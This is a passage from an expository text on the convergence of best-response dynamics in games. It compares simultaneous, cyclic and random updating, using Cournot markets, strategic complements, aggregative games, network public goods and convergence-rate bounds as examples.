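Both schedules converge if players react weakly enough to changes in each other's actions. Suppose there is a number κ below 1 such that a player's best response changes by at most κr when no other player's action changes by more than r. If every action is within r of its equilibrium value, each player who moves chooses an action within κr of its equilibrium value. Each round therefore multiplies the largest deviation by at most κ, whether the players move together or one at a time. The same argument works for any fair schedule.

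Daniel Gabay and Hervé Moulin gave a version of this condition in 1980. As Dindoš and Mezzetti (2006), in *Better-reply dynamics and global convergence to Nash equilibrium in aggregative games*, describe it, it compares second derivatives of a player's payoff. The one with respect to the player's own action must be larger in size than the sum of the cross derivatives with everyone else's actions. The slopes of the player's best response, taken without their signs, then add up to less than 1. (A single κ also requires this sum to stay below 1 by a fixed margin.)

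This is the continuous counterpart of solving a game by elimination. If all players know that actions lie within r of the equilibrium, they can rule out any action more than κr away, then any more than κ²r away, and so on. *The relationship between stability and uniqueness* (Hefti, 2014) cites Moulin's result that near an equilibrium, apart from borderline cases, elimination works exactly when the matrix of the slopes' absolute values has all its eigenvalues below 1 in absolute value.

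Ignoring the signs of the reactions is important. For simultaneous play alone, it is enough that the eigenvalues of the signed matrix are below 1 in magnitude. In the three-player example they are all zero because positive and negative reactions cancel out when everyone moves together, but taking turns disrupts this cancellation.

In Cournot's market, each firm's n − 1 slopes are all −½, so the contraction condition holds only for two firms. Cyclic play converges for any number of firms, so taking turns can make a large difference when players' reactions are symmetric. Hefti compares the schedules at symmetric equilibria of games with N identical players, where each best response has the same slope a with respect to every other player's action. Simultaneous play converges from nearby if a is between −1/(N − 1) and 1/(N − 1), and cyclic play if a is between −1 and 1/(N − 1). Taking turns therefore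 helps only when players respond to higher actions by lowering their own. Hefti checked the cyclic range by calculation for up to four players and numerically for more. Because all the slopes are equal, the theorem on the Gauss–Seidel method also proves convergence within this range for any N.

Players can also stabilise simultaneous play by moving only part of the way to their best response. Gabay and Moulin studied such relaxed procedures, according to Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan (2018) in *An Adjustment Process-based Algorithm with Error Bounds for Approximating a Nash Equilibrium*. If the four firms in the table each move halfway, each firm's output goes from 24 to 19, then 20.25, then 19.94. In general, n firms converge if they move less than 4/(n + 1) of the way.

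Another remedy is for one firm, say firm 1, to correctly predict the others' next outputs and respond to those, while the others respond to last period's outputs. Starting from 24 each, the other three firms each produce 14, then 21.5, then 19.6, and play converges. This has the same effect as a subset schedule in which firms 2, 3 and 4 move together and firm 1 moves straight after them. Hefti's formula shows that one such firm is enough for convergence in markets with up to six firms. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) also models markets with different types of firm, and recovers Theocharis's threshold of three firms as a special case.

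### When higher actions encourage higher actions

Actions are strategic complements if a player's best response never falls when others raise their actions. For example, advertising by one firm may make it worthwhile for rivals to advertise more. Games with this property can have several equilibria, and the contraction condition can fail.

If everyone starts at their lowest action, any first move is upward. When some players raise their actions, the others raise theirs or keep them, so actions never fall under either schedule. They also never rise above any equilibrium, because when all players' actions are at or below their equilibrium levels, so are their best responses. If best responses are continuous or there are finitely many actions, play therefore converges to the lowest equilibrium. By the same argument, play that starts at the highest actions falls to the highest equilibrium.

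Play from any other starting point stays between these two paths. If the lowest and highest equilibria are the same, both schedules converge from any starting point. If they differ, simultaneous play can cycle between them. Suppose two players choose effort levels from 1 to 5 and have the following best responses.

| Other player's effort | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

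From (1,1), clockwise and simultaneous updating both lead to (2,2), and from (5,5) both lead to (4,4). From (1,5), simultaneous play moves to (4,2) and then alternates between (2,4) and (4,2) forever. If the players instead take turns and player 1 moves first, play ends at (4,4).

Taking turns does not always prevent cycles either. In the circle where each player copies the neighbour on their left, actions are strategic complements, yet under one of the rotations the pattern moves round forever. Each player in the circle responds to a neighbour who does not respond to them. Kukushkin (2005), in *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, proves that one-at-a-time play always stops in finite games with mutual influence, where each player's best response rises with a weighted total of the others' actions and any two players give each other the same weight. Weights can be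 negative, so the theorem also covers strategic substitutes, where players respond to higher actions by lowering their own.

In one of his examples, owners of neighbouring car parks decide how much lighting to install. Light spills equally in both directions between any two car parks, and each owner installs less if the neighbours provide more. If there are only finitely many possible lighting levels, the owners reach an equilibrium whatever order they take turns in.

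When actions are continuous and best responses are discontinuous, play can converge to a profile that is not an equilibrium. In a two-player example by Kukushkin, play starts at (0,1), moves to (¼,1), (¼,¾), (⅜,¾) and (⅜,⅝), and approaches (½,½). But player 2's best response at (½,½) is ¼, so (½,½) is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is (1,0), which play could approach only by restarting from (½,½).

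### Games that depend on a total

Cournot's market is an aggregative game because a firm's profit depends only on its own output and total output. Dindoš and Mezzetti study aggregative games without assuming that players can work out a best response. At each step, a randomly chosen player tries a random action and keeps it only if it gives a higher payoff. The player may therefore stop short of the best response or overshoot it.

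They assume best responses have slopes above −1. For almost all such games, play converges to an equilibrium with probability 1 if the players' slopes all have the same sign at each equilibrium that is stable under a related continuous-time process. This sign can differ between equilibria. Cournot's market meets this condition for any number of firms, since all its slopes are −½.

The proof first shows that play gets close to an equilibrium. In the continuous-time process, all players adjust smoothly, and adding up their adjustments gives a single equation for total action. A single quantity that follows such an equation cannot cycle, so the process converges. Random trials eventually follow the path of this process closely. The condition on signs then keeps play near the equilibrium.

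Without that condition, play can get close to an equilibrium and then move away. In a two-player counterexample, player 1 wants to move in the opposite direction from player 2, while player 2 wants to follow player 1 and reacts strongly. The game has one equilibrium, but play under better replies almost never converges to it, however close it gets.

If players can choose only from a fine grid of actions, they reach an equilibrium of the grid game in finite time, even without the condition on signs. However, in the counterexample, the average time to reach one grows without limit as the grid becomes finer.

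### Public goods on a network

On a network, how strongly neighbours affect one another helps determine how long play takes. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, study players who benefit from their neighbours' efforts, such as households that gain warmth from the flats next door. Player i's best response is

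xᵢ = max(0, 1 − δ Σⱼ xⱼ),

where the sum covers i's neighbours and δ measures how well their effort replaces i's own. Turns are random.

At an equilibrium, some players may be inactive, with an effort of zero. Let λ be the lowest eigenvalue of the network that links the active players, which is zero or negative. Apart from borderline cases, the equilibrium is stable exactly when δ is below 1/|λ|. For a large number of players n, the distance to it after t turns then shrinks roughly like

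exp(−(1 + δλ)t/n).

Cournot's market is the case in which every firm is linked to every other and δ is ½, with output measured in units of 50. The lowest eigenvalue is then −1, so play in random turns converges for any number of firms, and in a large market deviations shrink by about 39 per cent every n turns. Simultaneous play depends on the largest eigenvalue, n − 1, and converges only if δ is below 1/(n − 1). With δ at ½, it does not converge for three or more firms.

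Convergence can be very slow when δ is close to the limit. On a ring of four players, λ is −2 and the limit is ½. By the formula, reducing the distance tenfold takes about 12 rounds of n turns if δ is 0.4 and 115 if it is 0.49.

The eigenvalues of the whole network do not determine how fast play converges. Misiak and Dziubiński compare two networks with the same eigenvalues, a ring of four plus an isolated player and a star of five. Near δ = ½, simulated play converged much more slowly on the ring. In the star, the central player is inactive at this value, so there are no links between active players to slow convergence.

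On larger networks, the main cause of delay was often a late change in which players were active. Play almost settles in one part of the network, then an inactive neighbour starts contributing and the players around it have to adjust again. On some networks, this can happen several times in a row.

### Rates when payoffs are uncertain

For simultaneous play without noise, Wang, Shen and colleagues, in *Convergence Analysis of the Best Response Algorithm for Time-Varying Games*, prove that the distance to equilibrium shrinks at each step by at least the factor

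L√(N − 1)/m,

if this is below 1. Here L measures how strongly others' actions affect a player's marginal cost, and m is the game's strong monotonicity, which measures how firmly players' combined incentives push them back towards equilibrium. Wang and colleagues call the condition tight because play oscillated in a two-firm test that violated it. But the standard two-firm Cournot market also violates it, with L and m both equal to 1, and its deviations halve at each step. Their proof uses only the curvature of each player's own cost, which is 2 in Cournot's market. With this value in place of m, the factor becomes (n − 1)/2 for n firms, which is exactly the size of the largest eigenvalue.

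Players may know their payoffs only through noisy samples. *On Synchronous, Asynchronous, and Randomized Best-Response schemes for computing equilibria* (Lei, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2017) studies players who approximate their best responses through many small steps, each based on one sample, and increase the accuracy over time. Each player's objective also includes a penalty for moving far from their previous action. If the penalised best responses contract, the average distance to equilibrium shrinks geometrically under all the schedules studied.

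The next table gives upper bounds, up to constant factors, on the number of samples that N players need to get within ε of equilibrium. In the table, w is the longest wait for a turn, h is the longest delay in learning others' actions, s is any small positive number, and c is a positive number that depends on how the random scheme picks players. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.

| Schedule | Bound on samples |
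|---|---|
| Simultaneous | N/ε² |
| Random subsets | (√N/ε)^(2 + 2c + s) |
| Asynchronous, any order | (1/ε)^(2w(1 + ⌈h/w⌉) + s) |
| Asynchronous, fixed cyclic order | (1/ε)^(2(1 + ⌈h/N⌉) + s) |

For four players without delays who each wait at most four steps, the bound for an arbitrary order grows like 1/ε⁸, while the bound for a fixed cyclic order grows like 1/ε². At an error of 0.1, these are 100 million and 100, ignoring constants and s. The arbitrary-order bound covers the worst order the waiting limit allows, so typical orders may do much better. The simultaneous bound matches the best possible rate for standard methods of this kind, even for a single decision-maker.

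These bounds apply only to games that pass the contraction test, so they do not show that simultaneous updating is better in general. Cournot's market with three or more firms fails Lei and colleagues' test however large the penalty is, because the test does not account for the signs of players' reactions. Yet without noise, a penalty has the same effect as moving only part of the way to the best response, and a large enough penalty makes simultaneous play converge for any number of firms.
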